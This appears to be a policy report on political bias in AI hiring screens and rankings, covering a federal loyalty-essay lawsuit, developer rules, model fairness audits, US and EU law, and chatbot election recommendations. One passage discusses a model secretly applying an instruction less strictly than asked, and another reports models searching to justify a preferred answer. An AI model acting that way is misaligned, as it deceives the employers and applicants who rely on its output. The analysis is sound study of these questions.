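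Three federal unions sued over the question in November 2025, calling it a loyalty question that penalises applicants for their views. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, answered that the essays were optional and that hiring decisions "cannot consider political or ideological beliefs", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*. Part of the question has some merit, since civil servants carry out the lawful policies of presidents they didn't vote for, and a policy analyst should be able to explain how an order would work in practice. But asking which orders are "significant to you" encourages applicants to declare support, and it's hard to see how a laundry worker's answer could show whether they can do the job.

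In June 2026, after seven months without a ruling, the unions asked a federal appeals court to order the trial judge to decide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Worker Unions Ask Court to Force Loyalty Question Ruling* (2026). There seems to have been no decision since.

It is also unclear how much the answers count. According to a summary in Particle.news' *Federal Unions Sue OPM Over ‘Loyalty’ Essay in Merit Hiring Plan*, the unions cite OPM training and guidance as evidence that agencies weigh the answers and that senior political officials review them, despite assurances that nobody scores them. Lawfare reports that the plan also has agency leaders or their designees hold a final interview to confirm "organizational fit and commitment to American ideals". These accounts describe people reading the answers, and no public evidence shows that software scored them.

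If an agency did give the essays to an evaluator model, it could unintentionally create a loyalty filter. Suppose the agency tells the model only to score each answer from 1 to 10 for relevance and detail. An applicant who praises two executive orders and describes how to enforce them might get a 9. One who writes politely that the job has nothing to do with either order might get a 3, and one who skips the optional question might get a 1 for an incomplete form. The model would have followed its instructions exactly, though they contain nothing about politics. The mirrored test would also miss the problem, because the instructions don't name a party to swap. To detect it, the auditor would have to submit the same application with an enthusiastic answer, a neutral one and a blank, and compare the scores.

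### What developers tell their models

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction from a business if there is "plausibly a legitimate business reason" for it, even an unstated one. Claude should give the business less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. A business cannot direct Claude to take part in illegal discrimination against users on the basis of protected characteristics.

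That last rule doesn't fit hiring well, because the applicant is usually not the user but someone whose résumé the employer has pasted in. The constitution separately expects Claude not to harm third parties on a client's behalf. That would cover applicants, but it leaves more to Claude's judgement. Party affiliation is also a protected characteristic in some places and not others, so the same filter could break the rule in Washington, DC, but not in Texas.

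The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed models to treat similar cases consistently and not to discriminate by protected traits unless the law requires it. It also instructed them to adopt a user's or developer's own definition of fairness if they supply one. The second rule defers almost entirely to the user or developer, and it can conflict with the first. For example, an employer might define fairness as making up for years in which the other party's supporters got all the jobs.

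Neither set of rules would clearly have stopped Fox. He asked ChatGPT to classify descriptions and never mentioned cancelling anything. A historian studying how the NEH's interests had changed could have sent the same prompt. A model that refused it would have failed the historian, and Fox could have gone back to his keyword search. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, which came after the cancellations, forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. But Fox was a human reviewer of a sort, and he never rejected an answer. Such a rule protects people only if the reviewer has the time, the knowledge and some reason to disagree.

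Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also be open about declining all or part of a task, rather than hand over deliberately weaker work. A model that objected to a political filter and secretly applied it less strictly than instructed would be substituting its own politics for the employer's, without the employer or the applicants knowing.

### Three requests

A model told to filter applicants by their politics can comply, ask for a job-related reason, refuse, or comply and disclose the filter in its output. The employer might be a political party that wants organisers who support it, a bakery that wants to reject everyone who votes for one party, or a government agency that wants to screen applicants for loyalty to the president.

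| | Party hiring organisers | Bakery rejecting one party's voters | Agency screening for loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Meets a real need of the job | Breaks the law in some places and not in others | Breaks the law for most posts |
| Ask for a reason | The party can answer in a sentence | The bakery has no good answer but can invent one | The answer shows whether the post is political |
| Refuse | Blocks a legitimate search | Protects applicants, unless the bakery uses another tool | Right for a laundry worker, wrong for a speechwriter |
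| Comply and disclose | Costs the party nothing | Gives rejected applicants evidence if they can see it | Leaves a record for inspectors and courts |

Complying is clearly best in the party's case, for the same reasons as with the campaign manager. A model that refused would make ordinary politics harder for the parties that used it. The model should treat every party that asks the same way.

The bakery is the hardest of the three cases for deference, because the filter may well be lawful in Texas and a deferential model would run it. Having the model refuse would mean the developer was setting a stricter rule than the state legislature has. That seems defensible if the rule is the same for both parties' voters. The developer would be declining to supply a service, and the owner could still read the applications and reject whomever the law allows. Asking the owner for a reason is less useful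 than it appears, since the owner can say that the counter staff "represent our values" and the model cannot check. It would still help an honest owner who has confused dislike of someone's politics with worry about how they'd treat customers.

Asking a question is more useful with the agency, because the legal answer depends on which job it is filling. If the agency replies that it is hiring a press secretary to speak for the president, the model can go ahead. If the job is in the laundry, or the agency won't say, the model should refuse and keep offering to score the applicants on their skills. The model should also ask what the agency means by "loyalty", because an employer can reasonably expect any employee to be willing to carry out lawful orders, but not to be personally devoted to a president.

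An employer who told the model to rank applicants by party support learns nothing new from a note in the output disclosing it. The note becomes useful when it reaches someone who can object, such as a second manager, an auditor or the applicant. McDonald objected to what he saw, and he testified that he did not think AI was a suitable tool for choosing which grants to end. He might have objected sooner and more broadly if the spreadsheet had named the source of its rationales, although DOGE overrode the objections he did make.

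### Who should decide

The best argument for deference is that it keeps a few companies from setting hiring policy for much of the economy. A handful of developers supply models to a very large number of employers, so they would be setting that policy if each decided which political criteria were acceptable, and neither voters nor employers could easily remove them. Their staff also have their own politics, and a developer that sincerely thought one party's supporters were dangerous could present a one-sided refusal as a safety measure. Elected legislatures have already made different choices about political discrimination, and deference leaves those choices in place.

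When a model defers to the employer, a court can also more easily hold the employer responsible. McMahon had no trouble holding the government responsible, because it had written the prompt. If ChatGPT had used its own judgment to accept some of Fox's requests and refuse others, the government would have had a better excuse.

But deference only requires the model to follow *lawful* criteria, and the model often can't tell which those are. The prompt may not include the purpose, the place or the job. Even the lawyers disagreed about the NEH cancellations, and the judgment came 13 months after the notices went out. By then several of the plaintiffs' grant periods had ended. Some of them had taken unpaid leave or turned down other work to do the research, so complying first and letting the courts decide later meant they lost a year.

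Scale makes this worse. A senior NEH official could recall only a couple of cancelled grants in about two decades there, whereas DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 in three weeks. An employer who wanted to reject one party's supporters used to need recruiters willing to do it, and any of them might have argued, resigned or called a journalist. With an evaluator model, one sentence of instructions covers every applicant, and if the employer uses the same instructions at all its branches, no local manager gets a chance to ignore them. Human objections are a limited safeguard, since McDonald objected and lost, but his email became evidence.

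Applicants may never find out that a model screened them by politics. The government first gave the court 27 documents about the cancellations, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. Its role became known only after McMahon ordered a fuller record, which added about 3,700 documents. An applicant rejected by a bakery's model gets a short email and has no reason to suspect a political filter unless the employer has to keep the instructions and show them to someone.

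## Rival political views of what fair hiring is

A model can ignore every applicant's party and still take a political side, because people disagree politically about what fair treatment by race and sex requires. Suppose a company hiring warehouse supervisors tells a model to give extra credit for a college degree. The model never uses race, but it shortlists Black applicants at a lower rate than other applicants because they are less likely to have degrees. Many conservatives would call this fair because the same rule applied to everyone, while many progressives would call it unfair unless the company could show that a supervisor needs a degree. However the company sets up the model, one of these groups will probably think it is biased.

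### Identical treatment and group correction

On the identical-treatment view, a hiring decision must stay the same when only the applicant's race or sex changes. The best argument for this view is that an employer who rejects someone because of race wrongs that person, and hiring others of the same race does not make up for it. The rule also means nobody has to decide how many people from each group should be hired. President Trump defended this view in his executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, April 2025). He argued that when employers face lawsuits over unequal results alone, they resort to "racial balancing" and give up useful tests.

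The group-correction view also forbids rejecting people because of race or sex, but it requires employers to look at results too. If a criterion has an adverse impact on one group, the employer must show that the job requires it or stop using it. The best argument for this view is that applying the same rule to everyone can prolong the effects of earlier discrimination. The Supreme Court first recognised claims based on adverse impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. The power company had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. For better jobs, it required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests, although White employees who had never met those requirements were doing the work well. Black applicants, many of whom had attended inferior segregated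 schools, were much less likely to meet them. The Court ruled against the company without requiring proof that it meant to discriminate.

The two views often agree in practice. *Disparate Impact Under Fire*, from the law firm Potomac Law, explains that employers may keep a criterion with unequal results if business necessity justifies it. Correcting for group disparities therefore does not by itself require quotas. Treating all applicants identically also allows a company to drop a pointless degree requirement for everyone.

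Rival views of fair hiring conflict when an employer changes a criterion because of its racial effect. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the firefighters who had earned promotion, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful.

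Congress has drawn on both views. In a 1991 act, it wrote the adverse-impact rule into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex.

### An audit of fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether models treat applicants the same regardless of race and sex. They took 6,007 advertisements for entry-level American jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview, at temperature zero. This gave 24,024 usable pairs for each of 14 models. A similar comparison of male and female names covered 13 models, with 48,048 pairs each.

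The results for seven of the models, with gaps in percentage points, were as follows. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the two applicants got different answers:

| Model | Released | Race gap | Sex gap | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12, favours White names | 1.92, favours men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.80, favours women | 9.5% |
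| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61, favours Black names | 1.85, favours women | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01, favours Black names | 0.84, favours women | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04, favours Black names | 2.12, favours women | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60, favours Black names | 0.67, favours women | 5.9% |

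Only the 2023 model favoured White names and men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant race gap. Two of those nine gaps, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models in the second comparison favoured women, and the other two showed no gap.

There is good evidence that later models no longer favour White names. The evidence for a reversal between generations is weaker, because GPT-3.5 is the only earlier model tested. It also accepted 91 percent of applicants, while most of the others accepted around half, so it did very little screening.

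Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable race gap in GPT-3.5 in 2023. Gao and colleagues attribute this to differences in quality among the résumés, but that explanation seems wrong because the 2023 study tested each résumé under several names. Sample size is a more likely reason. With 334 résumés and a threshold of 15 percent, the study could easily have missed a gap of two points.

GPT-5.4-mini looks neutral on average because the decisions that differed by name split almost evenly, with 871 favoring the White name and 904 favoring the Black name. But it gave the two names different answers in a larger share of pairs than GPT-3.5 did. Gao and colleagues did not repeat identical requests, so it is unknown how many of these differences were due to chance.

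### Studies that point in other directions

Keita and colleagues found that all five models estimated higher salaries for men in both recruiter roles. GPT-4o-mini, which appears in both studies, called back women more often in the callback study but, as an ordinary recruiter, estimated men's salaries $899 higher in the salary study. However, the résumés in the salary study also contained gendered descriptions. With those held constant, a male name, title and pronouns had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimate, so the model's two results are compatible.

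That explanation does not work for every model. When DeepSeek was given the ordinary recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised its salary estimate by about 1.5 percent, even when the description was the same. The DeepSeek model in the callback audit favoured women. A company that used a model both to choose whom to interview and to set salaries might interview more women and then offer them less.

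Race gaps in salary also varied by model. GPT-3.5 produced significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups, while Llama produced none. On average, Asian versions ranked highest and White and Native American versions lowest. Keita and colleagues also cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower. An overall result for "minorities" can therefore hide opposite results for particular groups.

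### Did developers over-correct?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from alignment training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. In their account, GPT-3.5 reproduced the preference for White names in its training text, later training pushed models too far the other way, and better methods have since brought them back towards neutrality.

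OpenAI's four models fit that pattern. The oldest favoured White names by 2.12 points, the next favoured Black names by 0.61, and the two most recent showed no significant gap. Other developers' models do not fit it, since GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Size may also matter, since the small Llama 3.1 had a 3.01-point gap and the much larger Llama 3.3 had no significant gap.

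The researchers also found that models favouring White names tended to favour men, and took this as a sign that one kind of training shifted both preferences. But the pattern depends almost entirely on GPT-3.5, and the correlation is close to zero among the other 12 models with figures for both race and gender. Over-correction remains plausible, especially since the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found also favoured Black and female applicants. Testing it would require running the same audit on one model before and after alignment training.

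### What each view would conclude from the numbers

Someone who believes in identical treatment would fault GPT-3.5 for favouring White names and nine later models for favouring Black ones. Gao and colleagues also consider a bias in either direction a failure.

Someone who believes in group correction might judge the later models less harshly. Keita and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which distinctively Black names lowered American employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. A small preference for such names at the screening stage could offset that later penalty. But it would be poorly targeted, because it would help applicants with distinctively Black names whether or not the employer discriminated, and would not help a Black applicant named Emily. Congress's ban on adjusting test scores by race might also prohibit it.

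The audit also does not test most of what group correction is meant to address. Both applicants in each pair had the same education and experience, so the audit could not detect a criterion that Black applicants meet less often. GPT-5.4-mini may ignore names and still give the warehouse applicants too much credit for their degrees.

All the models pass the four-fifths rule, the usual American check for adverse impact, on race. GPT-3.5 passes easily, because it accepted Black names at about 98 percent of the rate for White names. The only failure is on gender, where Claude 3 Haiku accepted men at about 79 percent of the rate for women. This rule, a common tool of the group-correction view, would therefore clear the one model biased against Black applicants and flag a model biased against men.

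### What the US government calls neutral

The Trump administration has adopted identical treatment as its hiring standard and treats much of the rival view as ideology. Its April 2025 order tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing adverse-impact rules, including those in Title VII. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law. The order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue.

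Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the adverse-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 the judge ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the software discriminated. The case matters for language models because it could make the vendor liable as well as the employer.

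The main text on the government's own models is the July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and be open about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The order's opening section counts race and sex discrimination, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI.

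A model that reshuffled a shortlist to narrow a racial gap would probably breach this standard. It is less clear what a model should do if a manager asks whether a degree requirement has held back Black applicants. The truth-seeking principle requires an accurate answer, which may involve one of the concepts on the list.

Agencies apply the order through memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which keeps both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vought, the head of the White House budget office, told agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing rules by March 2026. Vendors must supply usage policies, technical summaries, user guides and a way to report biased output. The memorandum covers language models regardless of how an agency uses them,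 so it applies to résumé screening. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

These rules do little to make hiring decisions neutral. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, but the memorandum's example, pairs of prompts on political topics, tests what a model says rather than whom it selects. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The neutrality principle bars developers only from *intentionally* building in partisan or ideological judgements, so an accidental gap like those in the audit might not breach it. It also makes an exception for judgements that the user asks for, so a loyalty filter that the agency wrote itself would not breach it either, though the First Amendment might still forbid the filter.

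### Colorado's change of course

Colorado came closest to writing group correction into AI law. Its 2024 act would have required developers and employers to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended adverse impact. The act exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination.

In December 2025 Trump criticised the act in another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that it might force models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He also ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

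The complaint about false results is valid for some remedies. If a model accurately predicts that an applicant will struggle in a job, a law that made it report otherwise would require a falsehood. But an employer can narrow a gap without changing any prediction, for example by dropping the credit for a degree or interviewing more people. And a score such as "7 out of 10 for judgement" depends on the definition of judgement that the employer and the model use, so a law that changed the score would not be falsifying a fact.

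Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI discrimination law on April 9, 2026, partly on free-speech grounds, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In its complaint, quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the department contends that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by using race and sex when they build their models.

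That argument conflates two uses of race. A developer needs to know applicants' race to check a model for a racial gap, but the model doesn't need it to score anyone. The government's point about the diversity exemption was stronger, because the exemption would have excused some unequal treatment of individuals.

The courts never settled the question. A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 act on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on May 14 the governor signed a replacement before the 2024 act had taken effect. The new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

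The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates procedure instead. From January 1, 2027, employers must tell applicants when a model will materially influence a decision. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, they must explain the model's role in plain language. Applicants can correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a person to reconsider. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overrule the model, and look at the primary evidence rather than simply default to the model's output. Justin Fox would not have met that standard, because he never opened the grant applications that ChatGPT classified for him.

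People on both sides can accept most of these rules because they give applicants information without defining a fair result. But the act exempts tools that only summarise information for human review, and a slanted summary can still keep someone from getting an interview. The act also voids contracts that shield a developer or employer from liability for its own discrimination, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

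The start date looks firm. The state's draft rules of October 2026 keep it, although the US Chamber of Commerce has asked for at least another year (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The state has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

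### The European rules

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system. The act also bans systems that infer political opinions from biometric data, including the facial recognition that worried Peters.

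These hiring rules were due to apply from August 2026. Monitaur, a vendor of AI governance software, describes a 16-month delay, which would move the date to December 2027. The ban on inferring politics from biometric data has applied since February 2025.

The act leaves the meaning of discrimination to other EU laws, which combine the two views differently from American law. They prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of adverse impact, and allow limited preferences for under-represented groups. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German rule that favoured women for promotion when candidates were equally qualified and women were under-represented, provided a man could still be chosen on his individual merits. A model choosing between two equally qualified candidates could lawfully follow such a rule in Germany, but the Trump administration would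 call the practice sex discrimination.

### Three ways to avoid taking sides

A developer could have its models follow local law. Elected legislatures would then settle the dispute, and the developer could show that it had not chosen the answer. But a legislature's answer is still political, and it may not last. Colorado replaced its law within five weeks of xAI's lawsuit. Enforcement can also differ from the law. Title VII still prohibits unjustified adverse impact, but federal agencies now have orders not to prioritize enforcing that prohibition. A model would have to follow either the statute or the president's policy. State laws also differ. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, so a national company may need different settings for the same job in Chicago and Dallas.

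Letting each employer choose the model's setting, within the law, would respect the disagreement among fair-minded employers. One company might want the model to disregard group results entirely, and another might want a warning whenever a criterion produces a large gap between groups. The objection is that most employers will keep whatever setting the model comes with, so the developer's default will determine how thousands of companies hire. Applicants also have no say in the setting, though they bear the consequences.

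The remaining option is to report results under both standards and leave the judgement to people. For the warehouse job, suppose changing an applicant's race never changes the score, but the model selects 20 percent of White applicants and 12 percent of Black applicants. If the model gave no credit for degrees, those figures would be 18 and 15 percent. The report would include all these results, along with any evidence that supervisors with degrees do better work. New York City already has a similar rule, which requires employers to commission and publish audits comparing selection rates by race and sex.

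Supporters of identical treatment can object that even the report favors one side. Publishing a racial gap invites lawsuits and bad press, which may push the company into the balancing that Trump's April order condemns. Omitting the gap would favor the other side, because nobody could then see whether the degree requirement was holding back Black applicants. The company must still decide whether to keep the requirement, and a report makes that decision easier when both standards support the same choice. If supervisors without degrees do the job just as well, the company can drop the requirement for everyone, and neither side has much reason to object.

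## Ranking and recommending when the subject is political

A report can give results under rival standards and let readers judge, but a ranking has to put someone first. If a user asks a chatbot how two governors did, it can answer that one has the better record on jobs and the other on health care, and people in both parties might accept that. If the user asks it to rank the governors, it has to decide how much jobs matter compared with health care, which is a large part of what the parties disagree about.

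### How the weights decide the order

Suppose governor A scores 9 out of 10 on jobs and 4 on health care, while governor B scores 6 and 8. If jobs get a share *w* of the total weight and health care gets the rest, A's total is 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and B's is 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*).

| Weight on jobs | Governor A | Governor B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.5 | 6.6 | A |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 | B |
| 30% | 5.5 | 7.4 | B |

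If *w* is the weight given to jobs, A's lead over B is 7*w* − 4, so A ranks higher only when jobs carry more than four-sevenths of the weight, or about 57 percent. Two people who agree on all four scores can still disagree about who was better because they weight jobs differently, and no weighting is neutral when people dispute the weights.

Equal weights favour B here, even though they may look like a fair compromise, and the result depends on how someone draws up the list of criteria. If the list split "jobs" into employment and wages, and each governor kept their jobs score on both, equal weights would put A ahead, 7.3 to 6.7.

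Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A governor who scored 5 on jobs and 3 on health care would rank below both A and B under any weighting, so a model could put that governor last without taking a side on which criterion matters more.

### Missouri and the presidents

In June 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that monitors technology companies, asked six chatbots to put the five most recent presidents in order, from best to worst, on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's Gemini put Donald Trump last. Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

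The request seems to name a single criterion, but the chatbots used different evidence to apply it. Grok and DeepSeek cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. Gemini cited his "very fine people on both sides" remark after the 2017 Charlottesville rally. DeepSeek treated that remark as a side issue and praised his response to the rally. According to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, chatbots also brought up the slur "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes.

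The group itself suggested another measure, the number of antisemitic incidents. It objected that ChatGPT and Meta AI ranked Joe Biden best although the Anti-Defamation League's count rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024. Ranking presidents by incidents, by policy towards Israel or by their own words could produce different orders, and presidents control only some of these.

A ranking can still be poorly supported, whatever criteria and weights are used. Meta AI's answer placed Biden first but included a disclaimer that its search results contained no direct information about his stance.

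On July 9, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, calls the request "a straightforward historical question". Bailey relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which forbids false advertising and other deception. He argued that slanted answers might deceive customers if the companies presented their chatbots as sources of undistorted fact. He also suggested that the companies could lose the federal "safe harbor" that protects websites from liability for content other people post.

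In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) asked whether the company had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour anyone because of political affiliation, and demanded every document on why its chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably. He wrote that Copilot put Trump last, but in the test he cited, Copilot was the chatbot that refused to give a ranking.

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined or did not respond to a journalist's request for comment, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. No company seems to have published a reply to Bailey. He has since left office, and the letters led to no lawsuit, as the free-speech group FIRE notes in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*.

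The theory had serious weaknesses. In *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, Brown (2025) argues that which president is "best" on any subject has no objective answer because it depends on a person's values. She adds that the safe harbor depends on who created the content, not on neutrality. The law professor Genevieve Lakier told Platformer that a state cannot threaten a consumer protection case to change how companies' products rank a president. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for the National Rifle Association in a similar dispute, in which a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop serving the group.

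Bailey also wrote only to companies whose chatbots had ranked Trump last or refused to give a ranking. If the problem was presenting a disputed ranking as fact, the chatbots that ranked Trump first had the same problem.

A narrower version of the theory is more plausible. A developer that advertised a neutral model but secretly trained it to rank one party's politicians low would be deceiving its customers, though a single unwelcome ranking doesn't prove that it did so. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on whether companies act deceptively when they steer outputs towards undisclosed ideological goals and away from what consumers request or reasonably expect (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). The draft, as quoted by the technology policy group TechFreedom (2026), also mentions AI's ability to "make good decisions", so its reasoning could apply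 to more than chatbots' answers. Printing the criteria beside a ranking would be a sensible defence, because the weighting would no longer be hidden.

### A forced vote in 479 races

On October 21, 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to recommend candidates in that year's US midterm elections. In the prompt, the researchers named a race, asked "Who should I vote for", and told the model to name one candidate and not to hedge or list both sides without deciding. They accessed both models through their APIs, the interfaces that software developers use, and let them search the web.

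They asked about each of 479 races three times. The following counts come from the published data as reported by 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, with the smaller figures worked out by subtraction:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers | 13 | 24 |
| **All answers** | **1,437** | **1,437** |

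Among answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time. As a share of all answers, including refusals, the figures fall to 75 and 66 percent.

GPT and Grok often picked candidates who were likely to lose. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report on the study.

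Since the prompt gave no criteria, the models had to choose their own. GPT more often searched for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Candidates from one party hold similar positions across the country, so a model that applies the same criteria everywhere will pick the same party nearly every time, even if its preference in each race is slight. The 97 percent figure therefore measures how consistent GPT's preference was, but not how strong it was.

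The models' lean may also have influenced what they searched for. Parikh suspects that both models were searching to justify a choice they already favoured, and GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. Grok departed from its preference in some cases, and was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal such as sexual harassment claims.

The sources differed as well. Grok's search results included X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT's results relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. But a model's sources can change with the question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced the sources five models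 used when voters asked about the Senate races and singled out Grok for its heavy use of The New York Times.

Convovo then switched off web search. In a 30-race sample where the prompt gave the candidates' names, GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined the other five races. Grok refused in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference comes from its training and Grok's from its searches. The evidence is fairly good for GPT but weaker for Grok, because a model that refuses to choose might still have a preference. 林 reports that in the full set of 479 races, with names and parties listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43. The test without search changed both the models' access to search and the information they had about candidates.

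Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers had not written and could not read. These may have contained instructions from the developer, so the test cannot separate Grok's own tendencies from the effects of any such instructions.

OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, because the researchers had used a developer API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation. The consumer apps for both models did refuse the same question, although Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple prompts. The objection is a good one if the concern is ordinary voters, but it is much less reassuring about hiring, because companies that build screening software also use APIs, and their instructions often require the model to choose.

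A political lean in election advice does not prove a lean in hiring, and neither do one-sided answers in conversation. Political leanings can fail to carry over even between much more similar tasks. Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models took centre-left positions on abstract questionnaires, but this lean did not carry over to their votes on real Swiss referendums. Grok and Mistral voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the referendums, regardless of the proposal's political direction.

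### Ways to respond

A model could refuse to recommend anyone, and most do when the prompt allows it. Chatbots largely avoided naming a party before Spain's general election, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to state a preference, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). Refusal leaves the decision with the voter and spares the developer some controversy, although Microsoft received a letter from Missouri even though its model refused. Refusal also helps candidates voters already know, since someone who can't get a comparison may rely on a familiar name or the party label.

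Some researchers want models to refuse more often. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave six older models pairs of near-identical statements about parties or leaders and asked which was more plausible. The models seldom refused. American Democrats received 600 positive associations and Republicans 48. A user loses little if a model refuses to choose between such statements, because neither came with evidence. A voter who asks how two candidates differ on housing loses more from a refusal, and a model can answer that question without endorsing either candidate.

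A refusal also needs a consistent reason. Vetto, a benchmark that uses the 2026 Brazilian election, checks whether a model that declines to endorse a candidate gives a principled reason or merely says the topic is sensitive. A principle such as "I don't endorse candidates in any election" is easy to apply to everyone, but a model that has to judge sensitivity could find one party's candidates more sensitive than another's.

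Asking the user for a criterion lets the person who will act on the answer decide how much each consideration matters. This works best for people who already know what they care about, and the facts can still be slanted. Before Japan's election in February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall gave models voters' policy positions and asked them to recommend a party. Five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters. According to Stanford FSI, the researchers attribute this to the information the models could reach online. A party can therefore gain when its material is easy for models to find, even if the user has stated the criteria.

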